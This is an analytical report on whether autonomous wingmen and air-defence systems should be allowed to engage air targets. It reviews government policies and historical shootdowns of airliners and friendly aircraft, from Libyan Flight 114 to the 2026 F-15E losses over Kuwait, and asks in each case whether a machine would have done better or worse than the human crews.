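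American policy may become more permissive. The Pentagon's doctrine for choosing targets, revised in April 2026, looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The unpublished document suggests that the speed of future war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which orders an update to the directive, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Either approval of every shot or limits set in advance would be compatible with that requirement.

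European governments have generally been more restrictive in their public statements. In 2021 France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partial autonomy under human command. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", which might include a person setting limits before launch. Eric Trappier, the head of the French aircraft maker Dassault, has stressed controlled and monitored AI for the next Rafale and its wingmen. The Strategist predicts that European countries will let wingmen shoot only with human permission, which is consistent with these statements.

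The clearest statement from Turkey is Baykar's plan for autonomous interception in designated airspace. This is a manufacturer's ambition, and the Turkish air force could still require a person to approve each shot. Foreign buyers might choose different rules for the same aircraft.

Kendall has acknowledged that if opponents had fully autonomous combat aircraft, the West would find it hard to keep people in control of its own. He has a point if large groups of wingmen fight under heavy jamming, because the side that needs human permission to fire might lose many of its shots. In a fight between a few aircraft with working links, the disadvantage is closer to the five seconds in the example above. The side that delegates more would also run a greater risk of shooting down airliners and its own aircraft, which could be a military problem as well as a moral one.

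None of these American, British or French rules permits a machine to choose air targets while forbidding it to choose ground targets. The exemptions for defensive weapons come closest to that distinction in practice, because most sudden attacks on ships and bases arrive by air. But the exemptions depend on whether the weapon is defensive and supervised and on what kind of target it attacks, and they would also cover a gun that protected a base from robotic vehicles.

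## Shootdowns of civilian aircraft

In the best-documented shootdowns of airliners, missiles fired from ships or from the ground killed more than twice as many people as fighters did. But the argument for autonomous engagement in the air concerns fighters and wingmen, which have different sensors from ship- and ground-based systems and can sometimes fly closer to look at a target.

### Death totals

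CTV News' *W5 finds more than 2K civilians killed in airplane shootdowns* (2021) counts 50 shootdowns of civilian flights, with 2,127 deaths, between the end of the Second World War and March 2021. The reporters took a database of 729 aircraft shot down since 1936 and removed the military ones, which were the majority. They included passenger, cargo, ambulance, survey, ferry and official state flights shot down with any type of weapon, but only if someone died.

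Other organisations count differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, cited a 2018 document that lists only three airliners destroyed by surface-to-air missiles other than shoulder-fired ones. It told CTV News that it knew of no intentional attack of this kind. IATA excludes such losses from its accident statistics because it considers them deliberate. Both can be right, since a crew may deliberately fire at an airliner it mistakes for a military aircraft.

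Six flights account for 1,219 of the 2,127 deaths, or 57 per cent. A seventh, in December 2024, came after the count ended.

| Flight | Weapon | Deaths | Official investigation | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan Arab Airlines 114, 1973 | Fighter's cannon | 108 | ICAO | Whether the crew understood the fighters' signals |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Fighter's missiles | 269 | ICAO, 1983 and 1993 | Whether the pilot recognised an airliner |
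| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Ship's missiles | 290 | US military and ICAO | Who was to blame, and how much a false report of a descent mattered |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | Ground-launched missile | 78 | Interstate Aviation Committee | Whether a Ukrainian missile hit it |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Ground-launched missile | 298 | Dutch Safety Board | Russia denies any part in it |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Ground-launched missiles | 176 | Iran's accident investigators | Whether one operator acted alone |
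| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Ground-launched missiles | 38 | Kazakhstan, preliminary report | How far Russia is to blame |

The 50 shootdowns killed an average of about 43 people, because many of the aircraft were small, but the six airliner shootdowns averaged 203 deaths. The 150 deaths per error assumed in the worked example on civilian risk is therefore reasonable for airliners but too high for civil aircraft in general.

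The 50 shootdowns together killed fewer than a tenth as many civilians as explosive weapons did in 2025 alone. This supports the claim that fighting in the air harms fewer civilians overall, but it doesn't show that each shot is safer, because nobody knows how many shots armed forces have fired with airliners in range.

### Airliners shot down by fighters

On 21 February 1973, Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114, a Boeing 727 bound for Cairo, lost its way in a sandstorm and flew over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel then occupied. Two Israeli F-4 fighters intercepted it in daylight. By Israel's account, the fighter pilots signalled by hand to the crew, who refused to land. The French captain had mistaken the fighters for Egyptian MiGs. When the crew realised they were off course and turned back towards Cairo, the Israelis thought the airliner was trying to escape. General David Elazar, Israel's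 chief of staff, authorised the attack, and cannon fire forced the airliner down in the desert.

The Israelis knew the aircraft was an airliner but feared that it was spying on an air base or would crash into a city or a nuclear research centre. An Israeli general claimed that the surviving co-pilot had admitted understanding the signals, but the cockpit recordings suggest that the crew was confused. The Israelis misjudged the aircraft's purpose, an error that better recognition of its type would not have prevented.

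A machine that could attack only enemy military aircraft would have held fire, but one ordered to attack any intruder that refused to land would probably have fired, because its software could detect the turn but could not determine that the crew were lost. Cabinet minutes released in 2023 show that ministers afterwards rejected a standing order against shooting down civil aircraft, so programmers working from Israel's orders at the time would have had no such rule to copy.

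In the shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, Soviet forces were mistaken about the aircraft's type as well as its purpose. On 1 September 1983 the Boeing 747 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul, hundreds of kilometres off course, probably because the crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode. Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft near Kamchatka when the airliner appeared close by. In its 1993 report, ICAO drew on the airliner's flight recorders and Soviet radio transcripts and concluded that the operators assumed the intruder was the RC-135.

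Fighters failed to catch the airliner over Kamchatka. Gennadi Osipovich approached it from behind in a Su-15 fighter as it neared Sakhalin. It was dark, and he reported that the airliner's lights were flashing. It did not answer his identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but no foreign airliner could have. He fired more than 200 cannon rounds as a warning, but they were not tracers, so the crew probably did not see them. The airliner then slowed as it climbed to an altitude that Tokyo's controllers had approved, and Osipovich thought it was trying to evade him.

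General Valery Kamensky, who commanded air defence in the Soviet Far East, wanted to find out whether the aircraft was civilian. General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded the Sokol air base on Sakhalin, replied that it had flown over Kamchatka, and ordered an attack if it crossed the border again. The aircraft was minutes from leaving Soviet airspace when Osipovich fired two missiles. ICAO found that the air defence command had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft, although some doubt remained about its identity.

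How much Osipovich could see is disputed. In interviews in the 1990s, he said he had seen two rows of windows and known the aircraft was a civil type, but that a civil type could be on a military mission. He said he had not told the controllers because they had not asked. These are recollections from years later, and his accounts vary. The lights he reported at the time are firmer evidence, and they should have raised doubts, because a spy plane has little reason to flash its lights over hostile territory.

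A machine with the same data and Kornukov's order would have fired, because the order depended on the aircraft crossing a border, and it did. A modern wingman with a better rule might have held fire. At 5 kilometres, the infrared camera in the earlier example would resolve about 24 centimetres, so a 747's 60-metre wingspan would span about 245 points and an RC-135's 40-metre wingspan about 165. Software could easily tell them apart, provided its library included the 747 and its rules prohibited attacks on airliners.

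Two less famous cases show the same problems. In 1982 an air-to-air missile destroyed a Gulfstream business jet carrying Algeria's foreign minister near the border between Iran and Turkey. Algerian investigators blamed an Iraqi fighter, but the range of the shot has not been publicly established. In 2001 a Peruvian air force jet shot down a missionaries' light aircraft, killing a woman and her baby daughter, after an American surveillance crew had flagged it as a possible drug flight. The CIA's inspector general found that crews in the anti-drug programme had routinely skipped the required identification and warning steps.

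### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus A300 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had taken off during the fighting from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's Aegis air defence system recorded what its radar detected and which buttons the crew pressed. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air*, compares those recordings with the crew's testimony.

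| Time (GMT) | What the ship's tapes show | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 87 km away | Marked it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 06:50 | A civil transponder code | Reported an F-14 fighter after a momentary military code on another console |
| 06:51 | 52 km away and closing | The captain said he would fire at 37 km unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire as it passed 37 km |
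| 06:53 | Still climbing | One operator began to report a descent, and the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 13,500 feet, about 15 km away | Two missiles hit it |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas and left it there as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only once, briefly, and the ship's main system received only the civil code.

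The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The tapes show a continuous climb, and the operator's screen would have shown it too. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, concluded that the operator could not have been reading the data on his screen. Two navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who already expects an attack misreads the evidence to fit that expectation. The officer advising the captain on air defence repeated the report without looking at the display in front of him, and the large shared screens did not show height.

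The captain, Will Rogers, authorised the shot. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force, had agreed to his plan on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired and had less than a minute to decide, while his ship was turning hard to aim its remaining gun at the boats.

His superiors disagreed about how much the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending mattered. Crist wrote in his endorsement of the report that it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,500 feet could still have attacked. He held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*,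 Crowe had first told the press that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

The warnings were also less useful than the ship's crew assumed. The ship sent five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* notes that the airliner could monitor only the civil frequency, and that its crew might not have realised the warnings were meant for them. ICAO's investigators found that only one warning was specific to the airliner and that the *Vincennes* could not hear civil air traffic control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Four weeks earlier, a British Airways flight had nearly collided with another airliner after obeying a different American ship's warning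 to turn.

A 1989 ICAO Council resolution, reproduced in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), attributes the "accidental destruction" of Iran Air Flight 655 to errors in identification. Iran had asked the council to condemn the shootdown and recognize it as an international crime. In its later case at the International Court of Justice, Iran said the airliner was in Iranian airspace when the missiles hit. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

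A machine would almost certainly have read the airliner's height correctly and probably would not have matched the stray military code to it. It could also have checked the aircraft against the airline timetable that the task force had sent its ships five days earlier. Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, so a search with a half-hour margin would have found it. Fogarty lists eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the shootdown, and ten civil flights scheduled for 3 July alone. If other days were similar, about nine in ten of these flights were civil. But that proportion leaves out other types of military aircraft, and an attack is more likely during a gunfight.

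Better data might not have saved the airliner. Crowe wrote that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. It was flying towards the ship, it did not answer, and it emitted no radar signal that could identify it. A machine programmed to shoot any such aircraft inside a set distance would have fired. With the captain's first limit of 37 kilometres, it would have fired almost two minutes before he did. Under the Gulf War rule that required positive evidence of an enemy type, it would probably have held fire.

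### Siberia Airlines 1812 and Malaysia Airlines 17

On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 broke up over the Black Sea while flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. Ukrainian forces were firing at target drones in an exercise in Crimea at the time. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents in several former Soviet states, concluded that a long-range S-200 missile had hit the airliner. Ukraine compensated the victims' families, but its courts later found the cause unproven.

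If the committee was right, the crew chose a proper target, but the missile flew on and hit an airliner more than 200 kilometres away. The failure came after launch, so replacing the crew with a machine would have made little difference unless it had also checked the airspace beyond the drone. The case applies to wingmen because their missiles can also miss, and the airspace behind a target may not be clear even when the airspace around it is.

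A Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, according to the Dutch Safety Board's 2015 report. An international criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in their absence. The court thought the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. Russia denies involvement.

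Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was at 33,000. About 160 airliners crossed the area that day. A Buk launcher can find and attack a target with its own radar, without the search radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it. A crew operating one alone would have had less information about the surrounding traffic, much like a wingman that had lost its radio links. No crew member has publicly explained what the launcher's screen showed, so nobody can say with confidence what a machine would have done with the same data. If the machine could also receive civil transponder signals, those would have been a good reason to hold fire.

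### Ukraine International 752

Ukraine International Flight 752 took off from Tehran at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran expected a counter-attack but had not closed its airspace, and other airliners had left safely that morning. The following account comes mostly from the March 2021 final report by Iran's accident investigators. It deserves caution because Iran denied the shootdown for three days and the investigators had limited authority over the military.

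A Revolutionary Guards crew had moved a Tor short-range missile system without resetting its north reference, so its bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west, and the operator concluded that it was hostile. His message to the command centre did not get through. Procedures required him to hold fire until he received an answer, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and launched a second missile about 30 seconds later.

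According to this account, nobody authorised the shot. In 2021, Canada's forensic investigators found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but they held Iran's leaders responsible for recklessness and incompetence. An association of victims' families believes the attack was deliberate.

The bearing error would have affected a machine as much as a person. If the true distance is *r* and the bearing is wrong by an angle *θ*, the target appears 2*r* sin(*θ*/2) from its real position. At 10 kilometres, an error of 105 degrees makes it appear almost 16 kilometres from where it is. Software could have detected the fault by comparing radar tracks with the positions that airliners broadcast, since every track would have been rotated by the same angle, but only if its designers had thought of that check and connected a receiver for the broadcasts.

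The answer also depends on whether the machine needed approval to fire. If it did, it would have held fire when the radio failed, and the 176 people aboard would probably have lived. If it could choose and attack targets by itself, the radio failure would not have mattered, and the false track might well have been enough to trigger an attack. The aircraft's height was a further clue, because it was climbing, while a cruise missile would normally fly low and level. A well-designed machine might have used that clue, and the operator should have used it too.

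### Civil aircraft mistaken for drones

Since 2022, air defence crews have spent much of their time looking for drones, which has created a new risk that they will mistake a civil aircraft for one. This risk weakens the case for autonomous engagement of targets with nobody aboard, where that case otherwise looks strongest.

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 reached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack on 25 December 2024. Satellite-navigation signals were unreliable and the Embraer 190 could not land. External objects damaged the aircraft, according to Kazakhstan's preliminary report, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025 President Putin said that two Russian missiles, fired at drones, had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. His statement makes the cause fairly certain, but it doesn't establish whether the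 missile crew mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a real drone nearby.

Soldiers in Denmark's Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots on 28 September 2025, during a fortnight of drone alarms. According to the defence command's first public evaluation, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (Forsvarskommandoen, 2026), someone saw a flying object at about 8:05 p.m., and a flight-tracking site showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, soldiers saw an object at 150 to 200 metres, and at about 8:20 they fired on the duty officer's orders. No relevant flights were overhead at that time, so the command thought it unlikely that they had fired at a crewed aircraft.

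The Danish broadcaster TV 2 then obtained a text message that contradicted this timeline (sUAS News, *‘They just shot at a plane’*, 2026). The army corrected itself on 1 October 2026. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the shots came between 8:06 and 8:08, while a Norwegian airliner was passing at 2,100 metres. *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) identifies the airliner as a Widerøe flight. The army had estimated the correct time before November 2025 but then published the later time, and the revised report does not explain why.

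The army still believes the targets were probably drones. The soldiers insist they fired in a different direction, and the army says the airliner never came closer than about 2,700 metres, out of range of their bullets. So it is confirmed that they fired while an airliner passed, but not that they aimed at it.

The new times make a mistake more plausible, because they remove the gap between the airliner and the shots. The low height witnesses reported doesn't rule out a mistake, because at night a person looking through a rifle sight can judge an object's angular size but not its distance. An aircraft 27 metres across at 2,700 metres looks as wide as a drone 1.8 metres across at 180 metres. A radar or laser rangefinder could have told them apart at once, and the defence command has identified a need for equipment that measures distance. The command received nearly 200 reports of flying objects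 in that fortnight and thinks it very likely that not all were drones.

The Israeli military acknowledged a clearer mistake in May 2026. Arnaout (2026) reports, citing Israeli media, that troops near the settlement of Beit El in the West Bank fired at a civilian aircraft on its way to Ben Gurion Airport because they thought it was a drone. Residents had reported drones, possibly after seeing a police drone. A change to the approach route had also brought aircraft over the area lower than usual. There were no reports of damage or injuries. The military did not say what kind of weapon the troops used.

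The evidence for a reported shootdown in Kolomna, near Moscow, in March 2026 is much weaker. UNN's *Near Moscow, air defense shot down a light-engine aircraft* cites unnamed Russian media for the claim that air defences mistook a light aircraft for a Ukrainian drone and killed both people aboard. It includes no official confirmation. The error is plausible because Ukraine uses converted light aircraft as drones, but the cause of the crash remains unconfirmed.

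If a ground battery did make an error at Kolomna, an autonomous wingman could make the same one just as easily. A light aircraft converted to fly without a pilot looks like any other light aircraft, so a closer look would help only if the camera could show whether someone was in the cockpit.

### How far the surface-missile cases apply to wingmen

A ship or missile battery is usually defending something and cannot move out of an approaching aircraft's way in time. A wingman on patrol can turn away, follow the contact or wait, and it has no crew to be killed if the contact is hostile. The pressure Captain Rogers faced would therefore be weaker for many wingmen, though not for one protecting a ship or a crewed tanker.

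A wingman may also have better evidence of an aircraft's type than Aegis, which Crowe wrote "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Some fighter radars can recognise the engines of an airliner flying straight towards them. At 37 kilometres, the 10-centimetre infrared lens from the earlier examples would resolve details about 1.8 metres across, so an Airbus A300's wings would span 25 points in the image and an F-14's at most 11.

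Weather could remove the camera's advantage. Fogarty gives visibility that day as 8 to 10 miles, which is less than half that distance, so a camera near sea level would probably have seen only haze. A wingman higher up might have had a clearer view, or could have flown closer. If it flew at 300 metres a second towards an airliner approaching at 240, the gap would shrink from 60 kilometres to 10 in about a minute and a half.

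The fighter pilots who shot down airliners in 1973 and 1983 had flown close enough to get a much better view than any missile crew on the ground. Their commanders still ordered them to fire because the commanders had misjudged why the aircraft were there. A closer look protects an airliner only if the rules require whoever decides to fire to take into account what the pilot sees.

A wingman that fires from 60 kilometres also does so without a closer look at its target, relying on radar tracks, transponder replies and reports from elsewhere, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The surface-missile cases are therefore a better guide to long-range air combat than the two famous fighter cases. The danger is probably lower than the surface-missile cases suggest if the wingman can recognise aircraft types and has time to wait, but they may be a fair comparison if it has orders to fire early at anything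 that does not answer.

### Human error and automation

Supporters of automation, including CNAS, usually reply that people caused these disasters. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that the leaked findings on Iran Air 655 blamed the crew for misreading the radar data. The tapes support part of this argument, because they show that the system recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly but the crew misreported it.

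Critics answer that an autonomous weapon would act on the same assumptions as the crews. People had decided before Flight 655 took off that an unidentified aircraft near an American ship should count as hostile. Soviet commanders assumed that an airliner would not have flown over Kamchatka. If programmers had written either assumption into software, the machine would have applied it without fatigue or panic and reached the same result. The machine might also have applied the assumption more often, because every wingman would run the same program, whereas one Soviet commander, Kamensky, at least asked whether the aircraft was civilian.

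Each side is right about different errors. Software is good at reading an altitude, checking a timetable and following a rule not to fire without permission. It is much less likely to correct a false assumption in its orders or a sensor fault that nobody anticipated. Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752 involved both kinds of error, while the Libyan and Korean cases mostly involved assumptions and orders.

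The errors that software could have corrected support a narrower use of software than autonomous engagement. A program that blocked unapproved shots, or shots at a climbing aircraft with a civil transponder code, would not need authority to choose targets. The American government's response in 1988 also aimed to help people decide. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports plans to modify the displays and test operators psychologically. Supporters of full autonomy can object that a crew under heavy attack might switch such a block off, or lose the ship because of it. That objection has some force during a missile raid, but less on a patrol with minutes to spare.

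A list of shootdowns also omits every occasion on which people correctly held fire. Fogarty reports at least 1,775 commercial flights through the Oman air traffic centre in one week of July 1988. At that rate, about 92,000 would have passed in a year. American ships had been escorting tankers for roughly that long, and they shot down one commercial flight. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine had an error rate below one in 92,000, testers would need about 276,000 flights without a mistake. Most of the commercial flights were high, on schedule and easy to recognise, so people's error rate on difficult contacts was certainly higher, but nobody recorded how many difficult contacts there were.

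## Military aircraft shot down by their own side

Closing the airspace keeps airliners away from a battle but leaves friendly military aircraft in it. The five mistakes described in this section, made between 1994 and 2026, destroyed eight American and British aircraft and killed 29 people. All eight were military types and no civil aircraft was involved, as the case for autonomous engagement in the air assumes, but the attackers still fired at the wrong aircraft.

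A rule that let an autonomous wingman attack only military aircraft would have protected none of these aircraft. The rule of distinction does not help either, because it protects civilians and does not cover mistaken attacks on one's own side. The attackers had to work out whose aircraft they had found, and in three of the five cases they also mistook the aircraft for a missile.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

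On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, including a US diplomat, allied officers and five Kurds. EurAsian Times reports that the pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 Hind gunships after IFF queries failed and both pilots tried to identify them by eye.

Several other safeguards had already failed, according to the Air Force investigation led by Major General James Andrus. The helicopters were using the IFF code for flights in Turkey instead of the one for Iraq. They answered the fighters' encrypted query for about a second and then stopped, which the investigators could not explain. The crew of an E-3 radar aircraft had labeled the helicopters as friendly, but the helicopters flew behind mountains, and a controller removed the label shortly before the F-15 pilots reported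 a contact. Nobody on the E-3 told the pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area.

The F-15 pilots also had a reason to expect an enemy. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone each day before other aircraft entered, so the pilots believed they were the first to arrive. But the Army helicopters routinely went in before the fighters.

The lead pilot then made a visual pass at roughly 230 metres a second, about 300 metres to one side of the helicopters and 150 metres above them. The helicopters were flying at perhaps 65 metres a second, so he was within 600 metres of one for about six seconds, and in that time he also had to avoid the sides of a valley. He was looking down at dark green aircraft against dark ground. Their external fuel tanks hung from stubs that resembled a Hind's short wings, and most of their painted American flags were on the sides and belly. He had had little training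 in recognising helicopters.

The lead pilot called out two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered "tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds, although the wingman later testified that he had not identified them as such. The second pass added almost no independent evidence because the wingman already had the lead pilot's identification in mind.

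The lead pilot decided to fire under the rules of engagement, and the E-3 crew did not object. Andrus's investigators blamed the pilots for misidentifying the Army helicopters, the E-3 crew for failing to act, and a headquarters for never properly including the helicopters in its flight planning. A court-martial acquitted the E-3's senior director, the only person to stand trial.

Software working from the same brief view might have made the same mistake, but radar offers a better way to tell the two helicopters apart. A Black Hawk has four main rotor blades turning about 4.3 times a second, so a blade passes a given point about 17 times a second. A Hind has five blades turning about 4 times a second, so a blade passes about 20 times a second. These rates are too fast for a pilot to count, but a radar needs a little over a third of a second to separate them. Although echoes from the valley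 floor would complicate the measurement, a machine could repeat it many times during the approach.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of the way the aircraft was flying. The criteria had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the few that Iraq might have. The battery queried the track and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without the crew noticing. The battery had not loaded the codes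 for a second, simpler IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had little access to information from other units.

The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They believed the missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

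A person approved this shot, so it was not an autonomous engagement. But the crew approved it based on the computer's label and a missing reply, and had no other source to check either against. Majumdar's point that fighter pilots depend on the computer for identification applied fully to this crew.

On 2 April another Patriot battery fired at a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Nobody clearly decided to shoot, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military autonomy. An officer ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready as a precaution, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were ready. If that account is right, this was the closest of the five cases to an autonomous engagement.

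The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found three main weaknesses: IFF worked poorly, batteries had too little information about the wider air picture, and the system's operating rules suited a different kind of war. Its designers had built the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, so it was largely automatic, and crews learned to trust it. In Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles, spread over a month, among 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

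Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, even a small rate of false alarms was dangerous. The test in the earlier example flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts and 1 per cent of others. Applied once to each missile and each friendly flight, it would flag all nine missiles and 410 of the 41,000 flights, so only about 2 per cent of its warnings would be right. For nine in ten warnings to be right, it could wrongly flag only one flight.

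Crews had no easy way to learn how far to trust the system, because it was usually right about real missiles and they seldom saw it fail in training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poorly suited to supervising a machine that almost never requires them to intervene. A supervisor who has approved a hundred correct warnings will probably approve the next one just as fast. More training with false alarms would help, but it is hard to keep crews sceptical through weeks in which the system makes no mistakes.

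### The jet hit by USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F from USS *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived, according to the US Central Command statement quoted by Janes. Task & Purpose (2026) reports that the cruiser fired at two F/A-18Fs and destroyed one.

The ship was defending against an attack by the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen. A Houthi spokesman claimed that the group had launched eight drones and 17 cruise missiles and had shot down the jet. Fortune (2024) notes that he offered no evidence that the group shot down the jet and had often exaggerated before, so his count of missiles may also be exaggerated.

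The jets were returning to the carrier when the ship's crew mistook them for incoming cruise missiles. The captain authorised the shots. The Navy's investigation, published about a year later, found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation also found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. According to other press accounts, the faults affected the ship's IFF equipment and the network the carrier's escorts use to share radar tracks.

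The Houthis had hardly any combat aircraft, so a fighter approaching an American carrier was almost certainly American. If the crew had recognised the contacts as fighters, they would have had strong evidence that the aircraft were friendly. As with the Patriots, the critical error was classifying an aircraft as a missile. A crew has only seconds to act against a missile, and a missing identification reply provides no information because missiles never reply.

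Nothing published suggests that the *Gettysburg* was in an automatic firing mode. Software with a working link to the carrier could have compared the two contacts with the list of jets due to land, and would have kept an accurate count of those jets during a raid. With the link down, it would have lacked the same information as the crew.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

At 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake, according to the firmest account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

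"Air defences" can mean missile batteries or fighters, and the command did not specify which. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. It does not identify the shooter, and it states that its figures may change as attribution changes.

Press reports go further. Three people familiar with initial reports told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was to blame, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). A US official told the newspaper that one pilot had launched three missiles, and a second official said the shots came soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's own sources said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground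 fire was no longer the leading theory, according to *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

The visible damage fits these reports. One F-15E fell with its engines burning and its vertical tails gone. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) considers this damage more typical of a small missile fired from behind than of a large surface-to-air missile. Video shows another jet, or perhaps the same one, flying straight and level until the explosion. The Aviationist points out that the F-15E has no sensor to warn of heat-seeking missiles, whereas a radar-guided one would normally have set off an alarm. The F/A-18 carries the heat-seeking AIM-9, whose warhead weighs only 9.4 kilograms, and this may help explain why everyone survived.

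An F/A-18 is therefore the most likely source of the missiles, but nobody has confirmed it. Early on, New Lines Magazine wrote that the consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. In June, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still called the claim about a single F/A-18 uncorroborated. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) said that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. Neither government appears to have published its findings by early December.

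It is not publicly known who or what classified the F-15Es as hostile, or who authorised the shots. Investigators were checking whether the F-15Es' IFF worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes and whether the two forces could talk to each other, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*. The article adds that the many radar and jamming signals in the area may have disrupted military communications.

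A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the incident was "perplexing". He said that if a contact beyond visual range does not give a friendly reply, the next step is to fly close enough to see it, and that a silent transponder is no reason to attack. He thought an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. That may be a little too confident, because Iran's F-14s and MiG-29s also have two engines and two tails, and a pilot approaching from behind at dawn mostly sees the engines and tails.

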